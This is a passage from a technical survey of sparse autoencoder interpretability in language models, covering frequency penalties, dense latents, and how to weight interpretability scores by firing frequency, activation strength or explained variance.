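where $M$ is the number of latents, $\hat{\omega}_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$ in the batch, and $\langle\hat{\omega}\rangle$ is the mean of these frequencies. The penalty depends only on the mean and not on the spread. Two latents that each fire on 20% of tokens cost the same as one that fires on 39.9% and another that fires on 0.1%. A latent can therefore become very frequent as long as its firings reduce the reconstruction error by enough to pay for themselves.

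The quadratic-frequency penalty adds a term in the square of each frequency:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{\omega}_i\left(1+\frac{\hat{\omega}_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The constant $\omega_0$ is the frequency at which the second term equals the first. The team tried 0.1 and 0.01. The table gives the average amount each penalty adds to the loss per firing, in units of $\lambda$.

| Firing frequency | L0 penalty | Quadratic, $\omega_0=0.1$ | Quadratic, $\omega_0=0.01$ |
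|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 40% | 1 | 5 | 41 |

Each extra firing also raises the penalty on the latent's existing firings, so the marginal penalty is even higher. At a frequency of 40% and $\omega_0=0.1$, one more firing adds $9\lambda$ to the penalty.

The sum of the squared frequencies equals $M$ times the sum of the squared mean and the variance, so at a fixed mean the new term penalizes variance in frequency. The team considered using the squared term alone, which would remove the need to choose $\omega_0$. But a rare latent's firings would then add almost nothing to the penalty, and training would push all the latents towards similar frequencies, leaving few rare ones as well as few frequent ones. Keeping the linear term leaves the lower end of the distribution roughly unchanged.

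JumpReLU dictionaries make it practical to penalize squared firing frequency. The number of times a latent fires usually doesn't change when its threshold moves slightly, so the count has no useful gradient for training. JumpReLU training estimates a gradient from activations near the threshold, and the same estimate works for this penalty.

At a given L0, the new penalty made reconstruction slightly worse than in standard JumpReLU dictionaries, though it still compared favourably with TopK and Gated. The penalty largely removed the high-frequency latents without noticeably changing the rest of the frequency distribution, particularly at $\omega_0=0.1$. Weighted interpretability scores tended to be better than for standard JumpReLU, and Smith and colleagues described the overall effect on them as neutral to positive. They did not test the new dictionaries extensively on practical tasks such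 as steering the model, and they were unsure whether removing frequent latents is the right aim.

Google DeepMind later used a version of the penalty on a much larger scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main sparsity penalty is the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target number. This controls L0 but not how the firings are divided among latents, so the team added a second penalty on latents that fire often. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models in the release used this second penalty. In a check of residual-stream dictionaries on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, an aggressive setting left no latents with a firing frequency above 10%.

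This ceiling limits how much any one latent can affect the weighted score. At an L0 of 10, a latent that fires on 90% of tokens accounts for 9% of all firings, while one that fires on 10% of tokens accounts for 1%.

### Splitting a dense latent into sparser ones

A penalty on firing frequency can make an uninterpretable latent harder to spot without making it more interpretable. Smith and colleagues concede that training may simply split each dense latent into several sparser ones that are about as uninterpretable, and that this could also be happening in Gated dictionaries.

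Splitting would not necessarily show up in the frequency distribution. Twenty latents that each fire on half of all tokens produce ten firings per token, and so do 200 latents that each fire on 5%. Those 200 are only 0.15% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents, so they would barely change the rest of the histogram. Splitting and a real improvement would therefore both produce a histogram that is missing its top end but otherwise looks unchanged.

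As in the 1,000-latent example, splitting alone doesn't change the weighted score, which rises only if the parts are easier to explain than the whole. Suppose L0 is 10, with six firings from ordinary latents that score 0.6 and four from dense latents that score 0.1. The weighted score is 0.40. If the dense latents split into parts that score 0.3, it rises to 0.48.

That can happen without anyone learning what the dense latents were for. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens in no obvious pattern is hard to describe, but a fragment of it that fires mostly after commas may be easy to predict. The description "fires after commas" would score well even if the model uses all the fragments together as a single quantity. The higher weighted scores under the new penalty could therefore come from better latents or from fragments that are easier to label. One way to check would be to look for groups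 of latents with nearly the same decoder direction and score each group's summed activations as one latent.

### Frequency and interpretability in other models

McDougall and colleagues also found that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable, using a detection-style test on residual-stream dictionaries at four layers of Gemma 3 1B. The frequency penalty had stopped high-frequency latents from forming in these dictionaries, so the decline is not confined to dense latents. Raising L0 improved reconstruction but did not significantly affect interpretability. Most of the 2025 weighted scores fell as L0 rose, but this result matches the one exception, which was also the only design that penalized frequent latents.

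The protein study mentioned earlier, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, by Jedryszek and Crook, is a more extreme case. It includes an early comparison of latents that reappear when the dictionary is retrained from a different random start with latents that do not. In that comparison, almost no latent in the high-frequency band had a clear interpretation.

This finding is weaker evidence that interpretability declines with frequency than it seems. The dictionary has 2,048 latents, of which 256 are active at each position along a protein's chain of amino acids, so the average latent is active at 12.5% of positions and already counts as dense by the usual 10% rule. In the lower band that the main study used, only 17 of the 141 latents reached 50% accuracy on the intruder test, where guessing gives 20%. The share of interpretable latents therefore fell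 by at most about 12 percentage points from that band to "almost none".

The intruder test may also be unsuited to frequent latents, because it needs an intruder example on which the latent does not fire, and these are harder to find for a latent that fires often. In the main study, the latent fired somewhere inside the intruder in 5.8% of trials, mostly for the densest latents. Removing those trials hardly changed the average accuracy, but the problem would probably be worse in the high-frequency band.

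The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the right intruder in 34.3% of trials, while a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3%. A frequent latent that tracked something about the protein's shape and fired on many kinds of amino acid could therefore look uninterpretable to this judge. Jedryszek and Crook limit their conclusions to one model, one layer and one judge.

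### The choice of text

The weighted score depends on the text because firing frequencies do. Suppose some of a dictionary's latents represent features of conversation and score 0.4 on average, while the rest represent features of web pages and score 0.8 on average. On web text, the conversation latents account for 10% of firings and the weighted score is 0.76. On chat transcripts, they account for 60% and the weighted score is 0.56, although the dictionary and the scores of its latents are the same.

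Smith and colleagues met this problem when they adapted the Gemma Scope dictionaries to conversation. The dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 had been trained only on ordinary training text formatted as user prompts. The team fine-tuned dictionaries on the model's own replies, which gave more weight to latents that are common in chat. In some runs, they first reset some of the latents so that new ones could form. When they reset none, dictionaries adapted from those for the base model had slightly better weighted scores than the original chat dictionaries. Resetting could bring the scores below those of the originals, but fine-tuning still made the dictionaries better at detecting harmful requests. The team suggested that the scores fell because the new chat latents had trained for much less time than the ones they replaced. When they also added prompts from the detection task to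 the training text, they found no significant difference in scores, and warned that the scores were hard to interpret because they depended so much on the dataset.

The choice of text also affects which latents can be scored. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares evaluation choices on four datasets and counts a latent as active only if its highest activation on the text passes a threshold. To get about 250 active latents, it draws 300 at random from a dictionary for the small Pythia-160M model, but 2,000 from one for the larger Apertus-8B. If these draws do yield about 250, then about 83% of the Pythia latents are active by this standard and only about 12% of the Apertus ones. Losing rare latents hardly affects a frequency-weighted score. The score still needs to be reported with the text and the firing threshold used, because scores that differ in either are not directly comparable.

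### Weighting by activation strength

Counting firings gives weak and strong activations equal weight, but explanations usually fit the strong ones best. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well passages matched a latent's proposed meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at different activation levels. They found that the latents became less specific as activation weakened. They suggest that some of this may come from slightly inaccurate explanations, whose errors show up mostly at low activations.

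A single score per latent doesn't show how interpretability differs between strong and weak firings. Paulo and Belrose, for example, divide a latent's firings into ten bands by strength and average the intruder accuracy over the bands. If a latent's score depends mainly on strong firings but most of its firings are weak, multiplying the score by the firing frequency counts the weak firings as more interpretable than they are.

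One alternative is to weight each latent by its total activation. Let $\bar{a}_i$ be the mean activation of latent $i$ on the tokens where it fires. The activation-weighted score is

$$S_{\mathrm{act}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\bar{a}_i\,\|d_i\|\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i\,\bar{a}_i\,\|d_i\|}$$

The weight must include the length of the decoder direction, $\|d_i\|$, because the scale of an activation is otherwise arbitrary. Doubling a latent's activations and halving the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but would double the latent's weight if the formula used only activations. Many dictionaries, including those in Gemma Scope 2, fix every decoder direction at length 1, so the factor drops out. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens with strength 1 then has the same weight as one that fires on 2% with strength 20.

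The same idea applies within a single latent. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 tokens, on 100 of them with strength 10 and on 900 with strength 1. Its explanation fits all the strong firings and 300 of the weak ones. The explanation then covers 400 of 1,000 firings, or 40%, but 1,300 of 1,900 units of total activation, or 68%. Scoring each firing this way avoids assuming that one score holds for a latent at every strength. It is laborious, since someone has to judge many individual firings of each latent.

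*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models that researchers deliberately gave a known quirk, and reports both kinds of share for latents related to that quirk. For each prompt, it takes every latent's highest activation on any token, then calculates the share of active latents that are relevant and the relevant latents' share of the total activation. This ignores how often a latent fires within the prompt, so one that fires on a single token counts as much as one that fires on every token with the same peak. The second figure is therefore closer to weighting by peak strength than to the formula above.

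Activation weighting also keeps latents that fire often but weakly from inflating the score, as they can under frequency weighting. In the 1,000-latent example, adding ten interpretable latents that fire very weakly on 40% of tokens would raise the interpretable share of firings from 31% to 59%, though the reconstruction would barely change. The activation-weighted share would barely change either. But a strong activation can make little difference to what the model does next, and total activation doesn't account for latents that fire together and cancel out.

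### Evaluations in 2026

Frequency-weighted scores still seem rare. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), like *ScopeSAE*, reports an unweighted average. Its average is over 1,000 latents from each family of dictionaries. For each latent, a judge reads four active and four inactive passages of 128 tokens, and the latent's score is the harmonic mean of the shares the judge gets right in each group. The harmonic mean is zero if either share is zero, so an explanation that matches every passage scores zero.

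With passages this long, the test may be unable to score dense latents. A latent that fired independently on 10% of tokens would be silent in only about one passage in 700,000. Real firings cluster, which makes silent passages more common, but the most frequent latents could still have too few of them. A frequency-weighted average would then require a different test as well as different weights, because the latents with the largest weights would have no scores.

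Usually only a few latents fire on most inputs, but they can supply a noticeable share of the firings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures firing frequencies across many dictionaries and finds that, in the median one, between 0.02% and 0.04% of latents fire on more than 90% of inputs. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents with an L0 of 50, that would be about three to six latents, which together would produce at least 6% to 12% of all firings. The most extreme case was a JumpReLU dictionary for a Pythia model, in which 10.18% of latents fired that often. Latents like these strongly affect a frequency-weighted result, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that they can be meaningful even when they score low.

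## Whether the most active latents are uninterpretable or not yet understood

A Gemma Scope dictionary for the last layer (layer 25) of Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents. Figures from Sun and colleagues imply that about 105 of them (0.6%) are dense, each firing on more than 10% of tokens. At an L0 of 60, these would produce at least 17% of all firings. Chen and Batson (2025) recall in *Interpretable dense features* that their team at Anthropic had often assumed such latents were noise.

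### Removing the dense subspace

If dense latents came only from the way dictionaries are trained, they should reappear whatever activations a dictionary is trained on. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25. They trained a dictionary and found the subspace spanned by the directions of its dense latents. They then set the part of each activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new dictionary on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

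The new dictionary had almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents either, since their number leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

So dense latents depend on something in the activations, but this doesn't show that each one has its own meaning. The control also matched the number of latents removed rather than the amount of variance, and dense latents probably lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of variance from elsewhere.

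### Opposite-facing pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared both the decoder direction $d_i$ of each latent and its encoder direction $e_i$, the row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ that determines when it fires. The antipodality score of latent $i$ is

$$A_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

If two latents are exactly opposite, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but scores were close to 1 only when both cosines were close to −1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 small and in TopK dictionaries.

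The pairs probably exist because most dictionaries do not allow negative activations, so a quantity that varies in both directions from a midpoint needs one latent for each side. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) instead keeps the activations with the largest absolute value, whatever their sign. One of its latents is positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when a pair of opposite latents is the best solution. Suppose each activation is a number $x$ along a single line, and the dictionary has a bias $b$ and is penalized slightly for latent activity. It can reconstruct $x$ almost perfectly, with a penalty proportional to the average of $|x-b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$. If $x$ equals its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum, and one latent is enough because all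 other values lie above it. Otherwise there are values on both sides of the median, and the best dictionary uses two opposite latents. More latents don't help, even if the values form separate clumps.

Under this argument, each latent in a pair fires at most half the time, which agrees with the 10% to 50% range that Sun and colleagues describe. Dorrell's derivation assumes an ideal encoder and the best possible bias, so latents in real dictionaries can exceed this limit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found some that fire on more than 90% of inputs. Dorrell also cites Sun and colleagues' finding that the pairs disappear when a dictionary allows negative activations.

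Gao and colleagues had earlier found opposite pairs among the ten densest latents of GPT-2 small dictionaries. The less frequent latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that training had failed to find a good solution and that this latent was cancelling spurious activations of the other. Cancelling requires both latents to fire on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an early workshop paper on dense latents, reports that the two latents in most pairs never fire together. If that also holds in GPT-2 small, the less frequent latent is more likely to represent the other side of a single scale than to cancel spurious activations.

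Splitting a scale between two latents can also change their scores. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that this can break one coherent direction into two mutually exclusive units, and a judge who sees only one of them may miss what the scale measures.

### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B with automatic tests.

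| Class | Test | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | Share of changes in the model's continuation that go the intended way when steering | Above 75% |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction within the ten directions that the output matrix reads least | Above 0.2 |
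| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens that the latent raises or lowers most that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well "noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb" predicts firing, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance) | Above 0.75 |
| PCA | Cosine similarity with the direction in which activations vary most | Above 0.75 |

Position latents are the easiest to accept as real. Predicting a full stop requires information about roughly how far into the sentence the current token is, so it makes sense for this information to be present on every token. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra newlines that the researchers inserted for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks. In GPT-2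 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents also tracked position. One fired on about 40% of tokens and was stronger later in the text, while the other fired on about 35% and was stronger earlier.

Alphabet latents relate to predictions of the next token. Latent 15287 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. A judge who reads the text where it fires may see no pattern, because the R appears in possible next tokens rather than in that text. A test of which tokens a latent makes more likely, like the one Bricken and colleagues ran, should reveal the pattern.

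The context-binding latents, found in the middle layers, are harder to assess. They fire on long stretches of text, but their apparent subject changes from document to document. Latent 7541 at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino in one text and on healthcare in another. Its opposite, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer in the casino text and on a press conference in the healthcare one. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair marks which of the current topics is active, whatever those topics are.

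Sun and colleagues tested this by steering, having Gemma continue a text first normally and then with one latent of the pair strongly active. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages on which one latent or the other had fired. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, it rated only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This fits the binding idea, though Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general property that is merely hard to name. Either way, a standard explanation built from snippets of many documents would be vague. For latent 7541, examples from one document produced the description "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", while examples from several produced ones such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

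The PCA class is not really an interpretation, because knowing where its latents point explains why a dictionary would include them but not what the model uses them for. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025) linked dense latents in general to the main directions of variance. The later, fuller study found that one opposite pair mostly reconstructs the top direction and that the other dense latents do not, even when the top five directions are included.

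At layer 25, nullspace latents make up 40% of dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. Sun and colleagues explain a larger share of dense latents at this layer than at most others, and they say that they explained less than half overall. Even that figure depends on lenient cutoffs. If a latent mixes position equally with four unrelated quantities of the same variance, its correlation with position is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, and it still counts as a position latent.

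The taxonomy also counts each latent once, however often it fires. The seven dense alphabet latents that Sun and colleagues list fire on 11% to 16% of tokens, close to the 10% minimum for a dense latent. If all 21 average 14% and the other 84 dense latents average 25%, the alphabet class has 20% of the dense latents but only 12% of their firings. The share of dense firings that anyone has explained could therefore be well above or below the share of dense latents explained. The 10% minimum also excludes some latents of the same class, since another 93 at layer 25 pass the alphabet test but fire less often.

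### Nullspace latents and output entropy

Nullspace latents fire on text with no obvious pattern, and they mostly promote tokens that were rare in training. These latents look meaningless by ordinary standards, but some of them affect how confident the model's predictions are.

At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one number per vocabulary token, from which the model computes probabilities. The matrix maps some directions to nearly zero, and these form its approximate nullspace. Much of the residual stream's length nevertheless lies in these directions.

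Sun and colleagues took the ten directions to which the matrix responds least and measured the share of each latent's encoder direction that lies within them. At layer 25, this share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the latents. Three quarters of the remaining latents were dense.

A component in the nullspace can still affect the output through RMSNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by its root-mean-square size before the unembedding. Let $u$ be the part of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ reads and $v$ the part in the nullspace, at right angles to $u$. With $n$ coordinates, and ignoring RMSNorm's learned scaling of each coordinate, the logits are roughly

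$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;W_U u}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}}$$

A larger $v$ adds almost nothing to the numerator but increases the denominator, so all the logits shrink together. Suppose there are two possible next tokens and their logits differ by 2 when $v$ is zero. Their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.37 nats. If $v$ grows until the residual stream is twice as long, the difference falls to 1. The same token is still more likely, but the probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the entropy rises to 0.58 nats.

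To test whether nullspace latents work this way, Sun and colleagues removed the information along one latent's direction at a time and measured the change in entropy. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones, and latent 14325 had the largest. Ablating it and its opposite, latent 13748, lowered the entropy, as the formula predicts if the two normally make $v$ larger. Holding the RMSNorm scale at its original value during the ablation removed most of the effect, so the effect seems to have come mainly through normalisation. The pair's combined activation also followed output entropy closely from token to token.

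Earlier work on neurons makes this more believable. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the last-layer neurons of GPT-2 small that write most strongly to the nullspace also act most through normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed entropy much more than prediction loss and had little effect on which tokens the model favoured.

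But some nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these may carry another signal, perhaps one related to attention sinks (tokens that attract attention regardless of their content). So although 40% of dense latents lie near the nullspace, a smaller share has a demonstrated role in setting confidence.

### Anthropic's ten densest features

Chen and Batson studied a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, which they call features. Each feature helps predict the outputs of MLP blocks at several layers. They examined the ten densest features and found plausible interpretations for six. Many of these concerned tokenisation or grammar, such as content words, newlines, commas, and places where a sentence or clause could end. The interpretations are informal and appeared in an update meant to be read like a colleague's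 preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

Chen and Batson were surprised that these dense features existed at all, because training with 30 million features could have split "comma" into thousands of features for commas in particular contexts. They suspected that all ten dense features had some interpretable role, including the four they could not interpret, because training had not split them this way.

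Chen and Batson found no opposite pairs among the transcoder features. The features for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5. The two features most complementary in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a similarity of only −0.14. They see no reason to expect such pairs, since the two sides of a scale in an SAE need not correspond to two steps with opposite effects in a transcoder. A frequency-weighted score for an SAE may therefore be of little use for judging a transcoder for the same model.

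### Noisy mixtures and shared subspaces

Position, alphabet and entropy-related latents are good evidence that some dense latents carry real signals that standard scoring misses. Sun and colleagues think others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows how training can produce such mixtures. It uses synthetic data with five features, each present 40% of the time, so two are present on average. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features, but at an L0 of 1.8 the latents for the other four each absorbed some of the first. If a dense latent formed this way, it is uninterpretable because of a flaw in the dictionary, and a dictionary with a better L0 might not have the problem.

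The removal experiment is some evidence that dense latents are not mainly mixtures of sparse features. If setting L0 too low caused such mixing, the remaining sparse features should have been mixed too, producing new dense latents. This isn't conclusive, because removing the subspace may also have removed the shared components that made mixing worthwhile.

Dense latents could also encode real signals jointly, even if no single latent matches any of them. Suppose the model represents position $p$ and uncertainty $q$ in two perpendicular directions, and both are present on every token. A dictionary can reconstruct them from $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$ just as well as from $p$ and $q$. If $p$ and $q$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, neither choice is sparser, so nothing in training favours $p$ and $q$ over the mixtures. Each mixture has a correlation of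 only 0.71 with position, so "position" would look like a mediocre explanation of either latent, even though position can be recovered exactly from the two together.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives the best evidence that this happens. Dictionaries trained from different random starts had nearly the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Sun and colleagues also found it hard to tell latents that track sentences from those that track paragraphs, and suggest that some may combine the two.

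Deng, Jin and colleagues treat the subspace as a unit in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained dictionaries alongside a linear component with 24 directions and no sparsity requirement. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing what the component had absorbed raised the model's prediction loss 7.5-fold, while removing the 24 directions of greatest variance raised it 2.8-fold. The two sets of directions were nearly identical, so small differences between them matter a great deal, and choosing directions by variance alone could miss much of the effect on loss.

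### How the weighted score would change

Suppose a dictionary has an L0 of 60 and 105 dense latents that fire on 20% of tokens on average. The dense latents produce 21 of the 60 firings per token, and sparse latents produce the other 39. If 80% of the sparse firings come from interpretable latents, the frequency-weighted share of interpretable latents is 52% when no dense latent is interpretable and 87% when all of them are. The share is 68% if interpretable latents produce 45% of the dense firings.

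If the dense latents are real signals, the score should rise towards 87% as researchers find better tests, even with the same dictionary. If they are noisy mixtures, 52% is a fair score for this dictionary, but a better one could score higher. Penalties on frequent latents, which Smith and colleagues tried, might then help, but they could also break up real dense signals, which is why Sun and colleagues object to them.

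If the latents are an arbitrary basis for a shared subspace, these percentages are the wrong measure, because retraining from another random start could give the same subspace different latents and a different score. It would be better to test whether a list of stated quantities, such as position and output entropy, predicts the activations within the whole subspace. But counting the subspace as one unit that is active on every token gives it only one of 40 firings. The weighted share is then between 78% and 81% whether or not anyone understands the subspace, even though Deng and colleagues' result suggests that the model may depend on it heavily.

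## Weighting latents by the activation variance they explain

Weighting latents by firing frequency makes a subspace's weight depend on how many latents share it. Weighting by variance explained should avoid this, because a subspace adds the same amount to the reconstruction whichever latents supply it. However, dividing the total among overlapping latents is hard.

### Three ways to divide the total

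Variance explained compares a dictionary's reconstruction error with the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. To divide the reconstruction among latents, let $r=\hat{x}-b_{\mathrm{dec}}=\sum_i f_i d_i$ be the reconstruction minus the bias. Its average squared length is

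$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r\|^2=\sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\|d_i\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\;d_i\cdot d_j$$

The first sum adds up each latent's own energy. The second adds up the cross terms between pairs of latents, which are positive when latents with similar directions fire together and negative when latents with opposing directions do. The cross term is zero for a pair that never fires on the same token.

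There are at least three ways to measure how much latent $i$ contributes:

- **Own energy** is $\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\|d_i\|^2$, which ignores the cross terms. The 1,000-latent example used this measure.
- **Removal** is the rise in squared error when someone sets the latent to zero, which works out as $\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\|d_i\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[f_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})]$.
- **Projection share** is $\mathbb{E}[f_i\,d_i\cdot r]$, which measures how far the latent's contribution points the same way as the whole reconstruction.

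If the reconstruction is perfect, removing a latent raises the squared error by the latent's own energy. If the dictionary's sparsity penalty shrinks activations, the rise is usually larger. Suppose a latent should contribute 10 units along its direction but contributes only 9. Its own energy is 81, but removing it raises the squared error from 1 to 100, a rise of 99.

Projection shares add up exactly to $\mathbb{E}\,\|r\|^2$, because the contributions $f_i d_i$ add up to $r$. Each latent's share is its own energy plus half of what its overlap with each of the other latents adds to the total.

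These formulas use squared length, whereas variance requires subtracting each latent's mean activation first. The difference is tiny for rare latents but not for dense ones. A latent that fires on a share $p$ of tokens, always at the same strength, keeps $1-p$ of its energy after the subtraction, which is 99.8% for a latent that fires on 0.2% of tokens and 60% for one that fires on 40%. In the 1,000-latent example, subtracting means would raise the interpretable share from 72% to about 80%.

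### Two latents that always fire together

Suppose a dictionary has two latents with unit-length decoder directions, and both fire on every token at strength 1. Assume that reconstruction is perfect and that variance is computed without subtracting means, since these latents are constant and would otherwise have zero variance. The results depend on the cosine between the two directions.

| | Cosine 0.8 | Cosine −0.8 |
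|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the reconstruction | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Own energy of each latent | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in error when one latent is removed | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two removal figures | 2 | 2 |
| Projection share of each latent | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The removal figures add up to only 2 of the 3.6 units when the cosine is 0.8, because the remaining latent still explains part of what the removed one did. With a cosine of −0.8, they add up to five times the total, because the latents mostly cancel and removing one leaves the other's contribution uncancelled.

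The choice of measure can therefore change an interpretability score. Suppose these two latents are interpretable, and a third, uninterpretable latent at right angles to both also fires on every token at strength 1. The interpretable share measured by own energy is 67%, whatever the cosine between the first two. The share measured by projection is 78% when that cosine is 0.8 and 29% when it is −0.8.

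Another option is to keep one latent, drop all the others and measure how much of the total it explains alone. In the two-latent dictionary with a cosine of 0.8, either latent alone explains 72% of the total, and removing it loses 28%. The average of these two figures is 50%, which is also the latent's projection share as a percentage of the total. The average equals the projection share for any latent or group of latents if the reconstruction is perfect.

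The projection share seems the best of these measures of how much of the reconstruction interpretable latents account for together, but it can be negative. If one latent fires at strength 1 and the other at strength 2, with a cosine of −0.8 between them, their projection shares are −0.6 and 2.4, which sum to 1.8. If only the stronger latent is interpretable, the weighted score is 2.4/1.8, or 133%. Someone who reports a projection-weighted score should therefore also report how much of the weight is negative.

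### How few latents supply most of the reconstruction

Variance is spread much less evenly among latents than firings are. Gao and colleagues measured each latent's average squared activation, which equals its own energy when decoder directions have length 1. The logarithms of these averages roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so some latents have far more energy than a typical one.

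Gao and colleagues also tested whether the strongest latents on a token are the most useful for reconstructing it. They trained a TopK dictionary to use $k$ latents per token, then varied how many it kept, $k'$. Reconstruction improved as $k'$ rose to $k$ and slightly beyond, which they call progressive recovery because the strongest latents give a rough version of the activation and weaker ones refine it. At larger $k'$, reconstruction became substantially worse. The extra latents beyond $k$ harmed the language model's predictions less than they harmed the reconstruction. Adding a second loss term, with a smaller weight, for reconstruction with $4k$ latents made recovery progressive at every $k'$, but slightly worsened reconstruction at $k$.

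Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gives figures for a much smaller dictionary of 1,024 latents, trained on GPT-2 small's activations at the last token of sentences that all follow one template. On average, 87 latents were active. The strongest latent on each input explained 25% of the variance, the strongest ten 84%, and the strongest twenty 95%. Ordinary text varies in many more ways than these sentences, so its variance is probably spread over more latents.

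EleutherAI tested how concentrated the effect on predictions is among the active latents. It used a dictionary of 131,000 latents at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 50 active on each token, and ran 100 sequences of 64 tokens. For each token, it rebuilt the activation from only some of the active latents, inserted the result into the model and measured the KL divergence between the new next-token predictions and the original ones. KL divergence is zero when the predictions match and grows as they differ. With only the strongest 20% of active latents, or about ten per token, the divergence was of the same order of magnitude as with all of them. When EleutherAI chose the latents at random, it needed nearly all of them to get a similar result.

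A divergence of "the same order of magnitude" could still be several times as large, and EleutherAI warns that the model's performance is probably significantly affected. The full dictionary is also an imperfect standard, since inserting it already makes the model worse. Still, the gap between the strongest latents and random ones suggests that counting all firings equally ignores important differences between them.

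Squaring the activations concentrates the weight further on the strongest firings. If ten latents fire at strength 5 on a token and forty fire at strength 1, the ten account for 20% of firings, 56% of total activation and 86% of own energy. A variance-weighted score therefore depends mostly on whether people can interpret the strongest firings.

### A single direction with most of the variance

In many models, the largest part of the variance comes from massive activations, which are unrelated to the meaning of the text. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first, and models use them to create attention sinks. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they caused 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models to lie along one direction.

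A dictionary can explain most of the variance by reconstructing the dominant direction and little else. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

The dominant direction also distorts how explained variance is divided among latents. In most of these dictionaries, a group of 38 to 106 latents, about 1% of those alive, jointly reconstructs this direction. Delisle and Tan call them tiles. Each tile points only partly along the dominant direction, and the tiles' components in other directions can cancel. For example, let the first coordinate be the dominant direction, and let two tiles have directions $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$. If both fire at strength 10, they add up to $(12,\,0)$. Removing the second leaves $(6,\,8)$, which is 6 units too short along the dominant direction and has an error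 of 8 units perpendicular to it.

To find out which of these errors harms predictions, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents with the largest effect on loss in each of four models and removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent, so most of the harm seems to come from broken cancellation. A removal test can therefore make a tile look important even when the model hardly uses its particular direction. The projection share handles this better because it doesn't count any part of a latent's contribution that the other latents fully cancel.

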